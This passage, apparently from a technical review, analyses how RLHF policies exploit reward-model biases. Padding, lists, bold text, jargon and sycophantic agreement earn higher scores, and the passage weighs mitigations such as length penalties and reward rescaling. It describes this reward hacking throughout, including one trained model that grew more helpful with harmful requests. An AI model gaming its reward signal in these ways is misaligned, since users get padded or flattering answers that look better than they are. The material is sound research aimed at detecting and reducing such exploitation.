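The shares of the reward gain explained by length, lists and stock phrases can't simply be added up, because the same text often triggers several rules. In the padded bread answer from the first section, deleting the three bullet points would remove three list items, three bold spans and 26 of the 83 words. If the reward then fell, the whole drop could be attributed to either the length rule or the formatting rule.

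Overlap can also exist inside the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that exploits based on length and on sycophancy occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. A policy they optimised for one also showed more of the other. But the two don't always increase together. The same paper cites a project in which training a model to sound warmer made it more sycophantic but shortened its responses from 877 characters to 734.

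Regression is the usual way to separate such features. The developer pools answers from before and after training and fits the reward to the feature counts, plus a marker for each prompt and one for the trained policy. If both models answer the same prompts equally often, the gain splits into

$$\Delta R = c + \sum_k b_k\,\Delta\bar{x}_k$$

where $b_k$ is the reward associated with one more unit of feature $k$, $\Delta\bar{x}_k$ is the rise in that feature's average, and $c$ is the gain left over at equal counts. Suppose 100 extra words go with 0.5 more reward, a list item with 0.05 and a stock phrase with 0.1. If the average answer gains 80 words, four list items and one phrase, these account for 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a total gain of 1, the remaining 0.3 is $c$.

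The regression can separate the effects of length and lists only if some answers are long without lists or short with them. If nearly every long answer is also a list, a slightly different sample could swap the shares of the reward gain attributed to each. Refitting the regression on random resamples of the prompts shows how stable the split is. The regression also assumes a straight-line relationship, which fails if the reward stops rising after a certain length.

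Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, split the credit for overlap more evenly. For each possible combination of features, the developer measures how much of the gain disappears after matching on that combination. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to this reduction, taken over all possible orders of introducing the features.

In an invented example where the apparent reward gain is 1, matching on length alone removes 0.6 of it, on lists alone 0.5, and on phrases alone 0.2. Matching on length plus either lists or phrases removes 0.7, on lists and phrases 0.6, and on all three 0.8.

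| Feature | Removed when matched alone | Added when matched last | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Lists | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Phrases | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The column for features matched alone adds up to more than the whole gain because it counts the overlap between features more than once. The column for features matched last omits this overlap. The Shapley shares add up to 0.8, apart from rounding.

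That total of 0.8 is the most useful number here because it stays the same however one divides it between length and lists. That division is partly a convention. If a reward model gives higher scores to long lists and the policy writes long lists, nothing about the answers determines how much of the higher score is due to length.

Three features require eight combinations, which is cheap, but ten would require 1,024. Matching also gets harder as features accumulate, because fewer answers agree on all of them. (Shapley values have another use in this field. *SCAR* (2025) divides the reward for a single answer among the parts of its text, which gives the policy a more detailed training signal but doesn't explain a gain between two models.)

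None of these methods shows that a feature caused the reward. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found that the parts of two reward models with the largest linear contributions to a score did not reliably matter when it intervened on them. That result concerns a model's internals rather than text features, but it's a good reason to check any feature that seems to explain a large share of the reward gain by deleting it and rescoring the answers.

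### How far newer work goes

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the reward gain that covers length, repetition, formatting and stock phrases together, or to have repeated the three-dataset bucket analysis on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, still treats the work of Singhal and colleagues as the cleanest precedent and notes that the evidence on this kind of length effect comes entirely from chat models trained with RLHF.

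*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) comes closest to a regression over several text features. The study trained eleven open models with GRPO in three invented settings (a life coach, a general adviser and a chatbot that discusses politics). A language model simulated the user and scored each answer by how satisfied that user would be. Some simulated users wanted approval for a harmful plan or a political opinion, so a policy could raise its reward by giving that approval.

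The researchers then regressed the reward for these users on a rating of how far the answer gave in and on hand-made text features. In the political setting, the rating explained most of the reward. In the advice settings, text features accounted for a sizeable part of what the regression explained, though the regression explained little of the life coach's reward. Caution phrases and plain refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. Asking the user a question raised it in both advice settings, and words like "however" raised it in the political one.

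Eshuijs and colleagues note that the coefficients describe only what earned reward among the answers their models wrote. The coefficients also explain differences in reward between answers, not the rise in reward during training. A phrase can have a large coefficient and contribute nothing to the gain if the policy uses it no more often than before.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, used a language model to propose features instead of starting with a list. Their method gives the model answers from successive stages of training and asks it to describe what is changing. The method then scores answers on each proposed description, keeps the description that best accounts for the reward not yet explained, and repeats.

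In a representative trial of a policy trained with GRPO against a small open reward model, the weights were 0.35 for specific and clear advice, 0.27 for length and verbosity, and 0.08 for greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts. A feature's contribution to the gain is its weight multiplied by the change in the feature, as in the regression above, so the 0.27 doesn't mean that length and verbosity explain 27% of the gain. If verbosity rose by 0.4 on its scale and specificity by 0.1, verbosity would contribute 0.108 and specificity only 0.035, even though verbosity has the smaller weight.

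Chen and colleagues report that their objectives capture over 90% of reward behaviour. They train a new policy on the discovered objectives, score it with the original reward model, and divide by the score of the policy trained on the original reward. This figure has the same problem as the share of the score in the regrading study, because it divides by the total score rather than the gain from training. In the RLCD setting of Singhal and colleagues, the average reward rose from 4.4 to 5.5, so a policy with no reward training would already get 80% by this measure.

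The human evidence is more modest. People saw responses from four policies and picked the one most like a response from the original policy. They chose the policy trained on the discovered objectives 35.6% of the time and the untrained model 20.6% of the time.

*Poolwise* (2026) offers some evidence that simple features leave much of the variation in rewards unexplained. Four kinds of statistical model, using text features and numerical representations of each answer's meaning, explained between 7% and 35% of the variance in rewards. As with the correlations above, features that explain little of the variance could still explain much of the gain, so the result doesn't show that newer reward models are hard to exploit.

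### Why a gain from length can be a real gain

Moving from short answers to long ones may improve them, but two WebGPT examples in Singhal and colleagues' paper show how much the effect can vary.

When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a paragraph of explanation. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model gave a single sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long, rambling paragraph about safety concerns and medical conditions, which concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

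Both answers moved from a short bucket to a long one, so the method attributes both changes to length, even though one answer became correct and the other became padded. Conversely, if a policy learns to add bold text or compliments without writing more, the method counts the increase in reward as non-length gain, even if the answers are no better. Real improvement could therefore account for more than the 2% left on WebGPT, and for none of the 53% on Stack.

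Some of the correlation between reward and length should remain even in a perfect reward model, because added length can improve an answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that rewards rise with length when the added tokens carry information. It also cites a finding that the relation flattens after roughly 100 tokens, as one would expect if the most useful points tend to come first.

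*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a single run in which a reward model was retrained with a correction aimed only at length. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on the hard cases in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on the easy cases, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one, so the reward model had apparently begun to penalize good answers for being long. Its accuracy on a broader test, RewardBench 2, dropped by 9.4 points.

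Still, higher scores don't always require longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues used a reward that took length into account, and their policies performed about as well as those trained with ordinary GRPO, with much less growth in answer length.

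## How often do the flagged features make an answer better?

How often a rule wrongly flags an answer depends heavily on which feature it checks for. In one controlled comparison, people preferred the more structured version of an answer about nine times in ten, but the padded version only one time in three. Most of the evidence is about which answer people preferred, though, and people sometimes prefer the worse one.

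### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length, so comparing ordinary answers can't isolate the effect of a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make counterfactual pairs, meant to differ in only one feature, for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to increase only one feature, such as length, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer. Rewriting tends to introduce small, unrequested changes, such as in tone or word choice, and in a comparison with the original, only the rewrite would have them. Comparing two rewrites reduces this problem but can't remove it, because one version has been rewritten once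 and the other twice.

The questions for length, structure and jargon were 100 single-sentence queries from Chatbot Arena. The 100 sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion that an answer could agree with, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The 100 vagueness questions asked about research on language processing, where a reader needs specifics. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

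The researchers calculated two rates for each feature. With $\Delta s_i$ as the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, the skew rate is

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The miscalibration rate is

$$\mathrm{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\,\big|$$

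where $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the version with more of the feature. A scorer can match the human skew rate and still disagree about individual answers. Suppose people prefer the longer version in the first two of four pairs and a reward model prefers it in the last two. Both have a skew rate of 50%, but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

The table gives averages for four open reward models. All four were trained on the same preference data, so they may share its faults.

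| Feature | People preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred it | Reward models disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | 89.5% | About 15% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Much less than the reward models | About 61% | Over 50% |

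(The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration over all five features, which was 39.4%.)

Structure has by far the lowest miscalibration rate, mainly because people and reward models both nearly always favor the structured version. Two scorers that each picked it at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of the pairs, so the low rate is weak evidence that the reward models can identify when structure helps.

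The same calculation makes the jargon result look worse. If the reward models had picked the jargon-heavy version in a random 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed with people about 49% of the time. They actually disagreed at least that often, so on these pairs their scores didn't help predict when people would accept jargon.

Based on these figures, a simple rule against jargon could improve on the reward models, but one against structure would do worse. Always choosing the plainer wording would go against the human majority in 21% of the jargon pairs, compared with over 50% for the reward models. Always choosing the less structured version would go against the majority in about 90% of the structure pairs, compared with 15% for the reward models.

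Overall, the reward models preferred the more sycophantic answer about as often as people did, and people were split almost evenly. The LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who trains against an LLM judge has more reason to look for agreeable wording than one who trains against these reward models. This test covers opinions, and a reward model that does well on it can still favor answers that agree with users who get a fact wrong, as Fein and colleagues found.

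The human votes are noisier than the percentages suggest. The agreement scores imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three voters chose the same version in only about 16% of length pairs, compared with 42% of structure pairs. Voters choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, or a little less if they can also declare a tie. With 89 usable length pairs, the true preference for longer versions could easily be 24% or 44% rather than the measured 33.7%.

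The vagueness votes have a different weakness. The questions required specialist knowledge, so the researchers voted on those pairs themselves, and they knew what the study was testing.

The extra length people rejected was padding by design, because GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the answer and change nothing else. The result supports penalizing padding, but it is little evidence of how people judge answers that are longer because they contain more information.

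### The cost of penalizing every list

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 answer pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A penalty large enough to make every structured answer lose would therefore contradict people's choice in about two-thirds of those pairs.

A milder penalty may not avoid this problem. It would change the result only when the two scores were close, but the reward model offers the least guidance on those pairs, and the 65.5% figure gives no reason to think that structure is a bad sign there.

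People may have chosen the structured answers because they were also longer or more accurate, so none of this proves that structure made the answers better. Jargon shows how misleading such a figure can be. In the same training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. When the researchers changed only the jargon, people chose the version with jargon in 20.9% of pairs. The answers with jargon in the training data probably had other merits that outweighed it.

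For structure, isolating the feature raised the figure instead, from 65.5% to about 90%. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. The questions also differed, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

Another reason for caution about the 90% is that the paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o actually received that instruction, the less structured versions may have kept much of their structure, and the comparison would be hard to interpret.

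### Estimating the effect of style from votes

Arena leaderboards have far more votes than an experiment like this, but their answers differ in many ways at once. Style control is a regression that extends the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends on how good the two models are and on how the two answers look:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\ln 10\,(r_A - r_B) + \gamma^{\top} z\big)$$

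Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' ratings, $z$ lists the differences in style, and $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each difference. The four style features are tokens, headers, list items and bold spans. For a feature with counts $f_A$ and $f_B$, the difference is

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

which the regression then rescales by its standard deviation over all the comparisons.

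For the padded and plain bread answers, counting words instead of tokens, the length difference is (83 − 32)/(83 + 32), or 0.44. The difference in list items is (3 − 0)/(3 + 0), or 1. It would also be 1 if the padded answer had thirty bullets, because the formula gives the maximum difference whenever one answer has list items and the other has none. A developer therefore can't use a coefficient from this regression to work out how many bullets are too many.

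Arena.ai, which runs the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, published coefficients in 2024. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated them again from new votes. In that project, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and people compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The agents then received the votes, trained their models further, and entered them in a second round.

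| Feature | Arena.ai, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold spans | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. With a coefficient of 0.249, each standard deviation of extra length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28. If the two models are otherwise equal, that raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

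In the 2024 figures, length matters much more than markdown. In the newer votes, lists have a substantial weight in both rounds, while the estimate for bold falls from 0.223 to almost zero. The two rounds had 795 and 1,096 votes, so much of the variation may be chance. Some of the votes were cast by people at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, and the models had also changed between rounds. A developer shouldn't use coefficients from one set of votes to set penalties for another.

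### When people want a longer answer

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These raw shares don't account for the possibility that better models wrote longer answers.

One model shows how a preference for length can be reasonable. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained it to give very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens, and it came last in the first round. After the agent saw the votes and trained the model for three more days, the median rose to 508 tokens. Even after adjustment for style, the model then trailed a reference model from NVIDIA by 35 rating points, down from 207. The reference model's expected share of the votes between them fell from 77% to 55%.

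If the adjustment worked as intended, people liked something about the new answers besides their length. The adjustment may not have worked fully, because the regression assumes the effect of length follows a fixed curve, and 61 tokens is an extreme case. The extra training could also have improved the answers in other ways.

Some models didn't need longer answers. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer length from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model after style control. A model trained by Step 5 Preview kept its answers at about 320 tokens and gained 98 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that length explains only part of the improvement.

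Extra length seems to help most when answers are short. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. A length rule with a high threshold should therefore cause fewer false positives than one that penalizes every extra word.

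### Bold, lists and the kind of question

The French study also shows how much an estimate can depend on which other features are in the regression. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation increase in a feature, controlling for which model wrote the answer.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
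| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |

(An asterisk marks an estimate that isn't clearly different from zero. The last column uses about 127,000 votes because some answers lacked the language measures.)

Considered alone, lists appear to raise the odds of winning by 16.8%, but almost all of this effect disappears once the regression includes features that tend to accompany lists. These percentages can't be compared directly with the RSI Arena coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in counts without dividing it by the total.

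The weak result for lists and the roughly 90% preference for structure in the rewriting experiment can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. An instruction to make an answer "more structured" could add headers, bold text and lists together, while the regression estimates what a list contributes when the other features stay the same. People may like visible organisation in general and care little about which kind of formatting provides it.

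Formatting also matters more for some tasks than others. Zilinskas and colleagues used keyword rules to sort the prompts by task. Bold was associated with 38.9% higher odds in requests for advice, 34.7% in summaries and 26.7% in explanations. For translation, the estimate was −11.8%, though the interval included zero. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds when the user wanted code and 6.1% lower odds when the user wanted a piece of writing.

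The results by task are exploratory. Nobody had checked the keyword rules against human labels, about a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories, and the intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons. The pattern for code blocks at least makes practical sense, since code blocks separate code from the surrounding text and preserve its layout.

Bold also had a much weaker association with votes in longer conversations. In a regression that included only formatting features, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning the vote after one user message, but 7.4% higher odds after two or more. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen a model respond to follow-up questions. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may have different questions or habits.

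### Repetition and vocabulary

In the full French regression, word variety, which is closely related to repetition, had the strongest positive association with winning. The measure is the share of distinct words in a 50-token window, averaged as the window moves through the answer. An increase of one standard deviation went with 16.8% higher odds of winning.

Answers that repeat the same words within a few sentences score low on this measure, so the result is consistent with people disliking repetition. The association remained when the researchers left out function words (+11.7%) and capitalised words, a rough substitute for names (+13.3%). It was also stronger in longer answers (16.5%) than in shorter ones (4.5%).

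This supports a repetition rule only indirectly. Variety can also come from specific or technical vocabulary, which may be what people valued. A closing summary that repeats something from 300 words earlier could also have normal variety within every window, although a trigram count for the whole answer would catch it.

### When the longer, more formatted answer loses

Liu and colleagues, who developed BiasReducer, built Arena-StyleConflict to test reward models on cases where style points to the wrong answer. They started from a public collection of 140,000 arena comparisons and kept English, single-turn examples with a clear winner and no code. They then selected pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but people chose the shorter one. The final set is a sample of 1,000 of these pairs.

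Five reward models chose the human favourite in 32.8% of the pairs on average. The worst model did so in 20.3% of pairs and the best in 50.7%, which is about chance. These pairs show that people often reject the longer, more formatted answer and that reward models are poor at predicting when they will.

The set doesn't show how often this happens, because it contains only pairs where it did. In RSI Arena, the shorter answer won 43% of votes when the lengths were nearly equal, 28% overall, and 19% when they were furthest apart. If arena votes in general are similar, the longer answer probably loses between a fifth and two-fifths of the pairs that meet the length condition. This is a rough estimate, and it ignores the markdown condition.

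Because of how Liu and colleagues selected the pairs, a rule can also score well on Arena-StyleConflict and still do badly in ordinary use. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, but if the longer answer wins 72% of the time in ordinary use, the rule would be wrong 72% of the time there. A developer who tunes a length penalty on this set needs a matching set in which the longer answer won, or the results will favour ever larger penalties.

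### Preferred and better

A vote for a formatted answer has at least two explanations. Formatting may sway people whatever the content, or better models may organise their answers more clearly. Style control removes a bias in the first case but takes some deserved credit from better models in the second. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that votes alone can't separate the two explanations.

Adjusting the French rankings for formatting slightly lowered their correlation with all seven tests of capability. If formatting were only a bias, the adjustment should have raised the correlation. On the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, it fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after a further adjustment for length and language. The comparisons covered between 10 and 38 models, and each of the changes from formatting control was small enough to be chance.

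In RSI Arena, votes also correlated with benchmark progress about as well without style control (0.73) as with it (0.72). These results give no evidence that style control makes a ranking a better measure of capability. They don't show that formatting is useful either, because most of these tests score correctness, not readability.

Voters can also miss serious problems. Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points relative to the reference model after style control. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (higher is worse). People comparing answers to ordinary questions had little chance of noticing this.

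*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that preference is a poor substitute for safety, even when experts judge the answers. The study collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model they preferred most got failing harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred. This comparison between models is weak, however, because they answered different mixes of cases.

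The ratings of individual pairs are more mixed. In 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, the clinician rated the preferred answer more harmless than the other in 54% of cases and less harmless in 4.0%. The clinician rated it more accurate in 61% and less accurate in 2.1%. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was more harmless about 93% of the time and more accurate about 97% of the time.

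Some of that agreement is to be expected because the same clinician gave both the ratings and the preference, and someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything. The main difficulty seems to be ties. The two answers had equal harmlessness ratings in 42% of the comparisons, so the preference in those cases must have depended on something else.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different groups of features predicted the choice, on a scale where 0 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, scored 0.588. But leaving out a needed test matters to a patient, so calling completeness a surface feature exaggerates the influence of presentation. All the features together scored 0.731, much less than the sum of the two groups' scores, so the groups overlap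 heavily.

The clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, but about 50% of the accuracy ratings for longer answers were failing, compared with 24% for shorter ones. Length may not have caused the errors, because difficult cases probably called for longer answers and also led to more mistakes. Still, a long answer that an expert prefers isn't necessarily reliable.

The researchers also used text rules to detect stock medical caution, such as refusals and advice to seek further care. These features had almost no power to predict preferences, at 0.0002 on the same scale. But few answers contained them, and a rare feature can't predict many choices even if it matters a great deal when present.

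None of these studies measured what readers understood or did afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from education. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and others on cues that highlight important material, such as headings and emphasis. It covered 103 studies and 12,201 people. On average, the cues helped people remember and apply the material, and reduced the mental effort they reported. This is a good reason to think that some formatting helps readers. But those studies used teaching materials, in which the cues presumably marked what mattered. A policy that learns to bold every other phrase doesn't show readers which parts are important.

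### Which features help, and where

The table separates a feature's effect on people's choices from its effect on the reader. "Unknown" in the third column means that the studies didn't isolate the feature or that the interval includes both gains and losses. The last column is mostly a matter of judgement.

| Feature | Kind of question or answer | Effect on being preferred | Effect on usefulness |
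|---|---|---|---|
| Padding without new content | Short general questions | Harms | Harms, since it takes longer to read |
| Extra length | Answers that are otherwise short | Helps | Probably helps |
| Extra length | Answers that are already long | Helps slightly | Unknown |
| More structure overall | Short general questions | Helps | Probably helps if it marks what matters |
| Bold | Advice, summaries, explanations, code | Helps | Unknown |
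| Bold | Translation, mathematics | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lists, with other formatting equal | Explanations | Helps | Unknown |
| Lists, with other formatting equal | Most other tasks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Code blocks | Requests for code | Helps | Probably helps |
| Code blocks | Pieces of writing | Harms | Unknown |
| Repeated words close together | Mixed questions in French | Probably harms | Probably harms |
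| Jargon | Short general questions | Harms | Probably harms for non-specialists |
| Vagueness | Research questions | Harms | Harms |
| Mild agreement | Questions that express an opinion | Neutral | Unknown |
| Refusals and advice to seek care | Clinical questions | Neutral, on thin evidence | Unknown |
| Stock openers and self-praise | Any | Unknown | Unknown |

A single average can hide these differences. In the French votes, code blocks were associated with only 0.8% higher odds of winning overall, though people preferred them in programming answers and didn't in letters and stories. A penalty based on that average would discourage code blocks equally in both.

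## What can be done with a flagged answer?

A developer can just count flagged answers or go as far as retraining the reward model. The stronger the intervention, the more damage a false positive does.

### Counting and regrading

The mildest option is to log the share of answers that trigger each rule and leave the reward alone. A mistaken flag then does no harm in training. Even a crude rule gives a usable trend if people have read a sample of answers and measured how often it errs. Suppose a rule catches a share $t$ of padded answers and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the others. If it flags a share $f$ of all answers, the share that are really padded is

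$$\frac{f-u}{t-u}$$

With $t = 0.8$ and $u = 0.1$, a rise in flags from 17% to 45% means that padding has spread from 10% of answers to 50%. This assumes that the error rates stay the same during training, but they may not. If the policy starts writing longer answers for good reasons, $u$ will also rise, so someone has to read a fresh sample of answers now and then to check the rates.

The next option is to send flagged answers to a stricter judge, told not to credit the flagged feature, and replace the original score with its score. *OPD Before RL* regraded answers this way. Each false positive adds one call to the judge, and the stricter judge may take points off a sound answer.

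A difference in strictness between judges matters in GRPO because a flagged answer graded by the stricter judge is compared with answers graded by the easier one. If the stricter judge scores everything 0.1 lower, a wrongly flagged answer loses 0.1 relative to the rest of its group. Regrading the whole group with the stricter judge fixes this but takes many more calls. If a rule flags 10% of answers at random, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flagged answer and would need regrading.

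### Dropping answers and subtracting penalties

A developer can also drop flagged answers from the batch before the update. In the bread group, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2, dropping the padded answer leaves three equal scores, so the prompt gives GRPO no reward signal. This stops training from rewarding the padding but doesn't discourage it. When a flag is wrong, training loses a legitimate answer. If the rule checks length, this happens mostly with questions that need long answers.

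Subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward does discourage the feature, even where it was useful. Suppose a share $p$ of flags are right, removing the feature improves those answers by $h$, and removing it from the wrongly flagged ones harms them by $b$. The penalty helps on average only if

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,b$$

If cutting padding raises an answer's score by 0.2 on some quality scale and cutting a needed step lowers it by 0.6, more than 75% of the flags have to be right for cutting flagged text to improve answers on average.

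Singhal and colleagues tried several such measures in 2023. Their length penalty was

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is a length they didn't want answers to exceed and $\sigma$ is a moving average of the reward's standard deviation. An answer of half that length gains $0.5\sigma$, and one half as long again loses $0.5\sigma$. In other runs they replaced answers above a length threshold with random others from the batch, or tripled the KL price to 0.12. They also tried balancing the reward model's training data, by discarding pairs until the longer answer lost as often as it won at each size of length gap.

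The table gives average length in tokens and, in brackets, how often simulated annotators preferred each policy to the one from ordinary PPO. "Failed" means the reward didn't rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Higher KL price | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
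| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 (44%) |
| Long answers omitted | 127 (48%) | Failed | Failed |
| Balanced preference data | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |

Penalizing length and omitting long answers each stopped the policy from learning on two of the three datasets. The researchers also tried variants, such as a penalty that starts only past a threshold, and these failed in similar ways. A lack of anything else to learn can explain only part of the length penalty's failure. On WebGPT, only 2% of the ordinary gain remained at matched length, so the policy had little to learn besides length. But the penalty also failed on Stack, where more than half of the gain remained.

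When training worked, answers were still longer than the SFT model's in all but one case. Some of the trade-offs were still good. On WebGPT, omitting long answers cut the average length from 230 tokens to 127, and the annotators' preference rate of 48% was within sampling error of an even split.

The exception is balanced data on Stack, which brought the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained on that reward model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But the balanced reward model was less accurate on held-out pairs (61.9% against 70%), so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the reward model that produced the worse policy. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62), so the bias there didn't come only from longer answers winning more often.

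### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

A subtracted length penalty lets the policy earn reward by being brief, however bad the answer is. Li, Lou and colleagues identify this as the main fault of such penalties, and GRPO makes it worse. If four wrong answers all score 0 and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, a penalty of $c$ per 100 tokens gives them rewards of $-c$, $-2c$, $-3c$ and $-4c$. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.34 whether $c$ is 1 or 0.001. Making the penalty smaller therefore doesn't help when the rewards in a group differ only by the length penalty.

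Li, Lou and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. Each time, length fell quickly and the task reward got worse. Training with the Kimi k1.5 length term collapsed.

Some developers penalise length only when the answer is correct. This requires a reward that marks each answer right or wrong, and it can still lower scores. One such rule left scores on the hard AIME 2024 problems unchanged but cut the score on the easier MATH500 from 87.2 to 76.0 with a weak penalty and to 60.5 with a stronger one.

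The method that Li, Lou and colleagues propose, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward instead:

$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer with reward 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, so the four wrong answers above no longer teach the policy anything. If the only correct answer in a group is also the longest, it still beats the rest. A false positive therefore costs much less than it does under a fixed deduction.

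The rule needs rewards that are never negative, because shrinking a negative reward would favour long answers. For chat, the researchers subtract a reference answer's score from the answer's own score and pass the difference through a sigmoid, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

In the bread group, with a plain answer as the reference, the padded answer starts at 0.73 and the plain ones at 0.50. After rescaling, the padded answer still scores higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.41 for the shortest plain one. If the reward model had scored the padded answer only half a point above the plain ones, instead of a whole point, the padded answer would have ended at 0.39, just below the group's average. GR3 therefore removes the reward for padding when the reward model scores the padded answer slightly higher, but not when it scores it much higher.

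To choose $\alpha$, the researchers considered a hypothetical answer with the group's best reward and the group's average length. Its rescaled reward should be no lower than the group's average. They measured how often this condition held early in training and used the largest $\alpha$ for which it almost always held. They also left out groups in which every answer had the top reward, since only length would separate those answers. With $\alpha = 1$, answers became much shorter but improved little.

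The chat results are for Qwen3 models trained against one reward model, with average tokens in brackets.

| Policy and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
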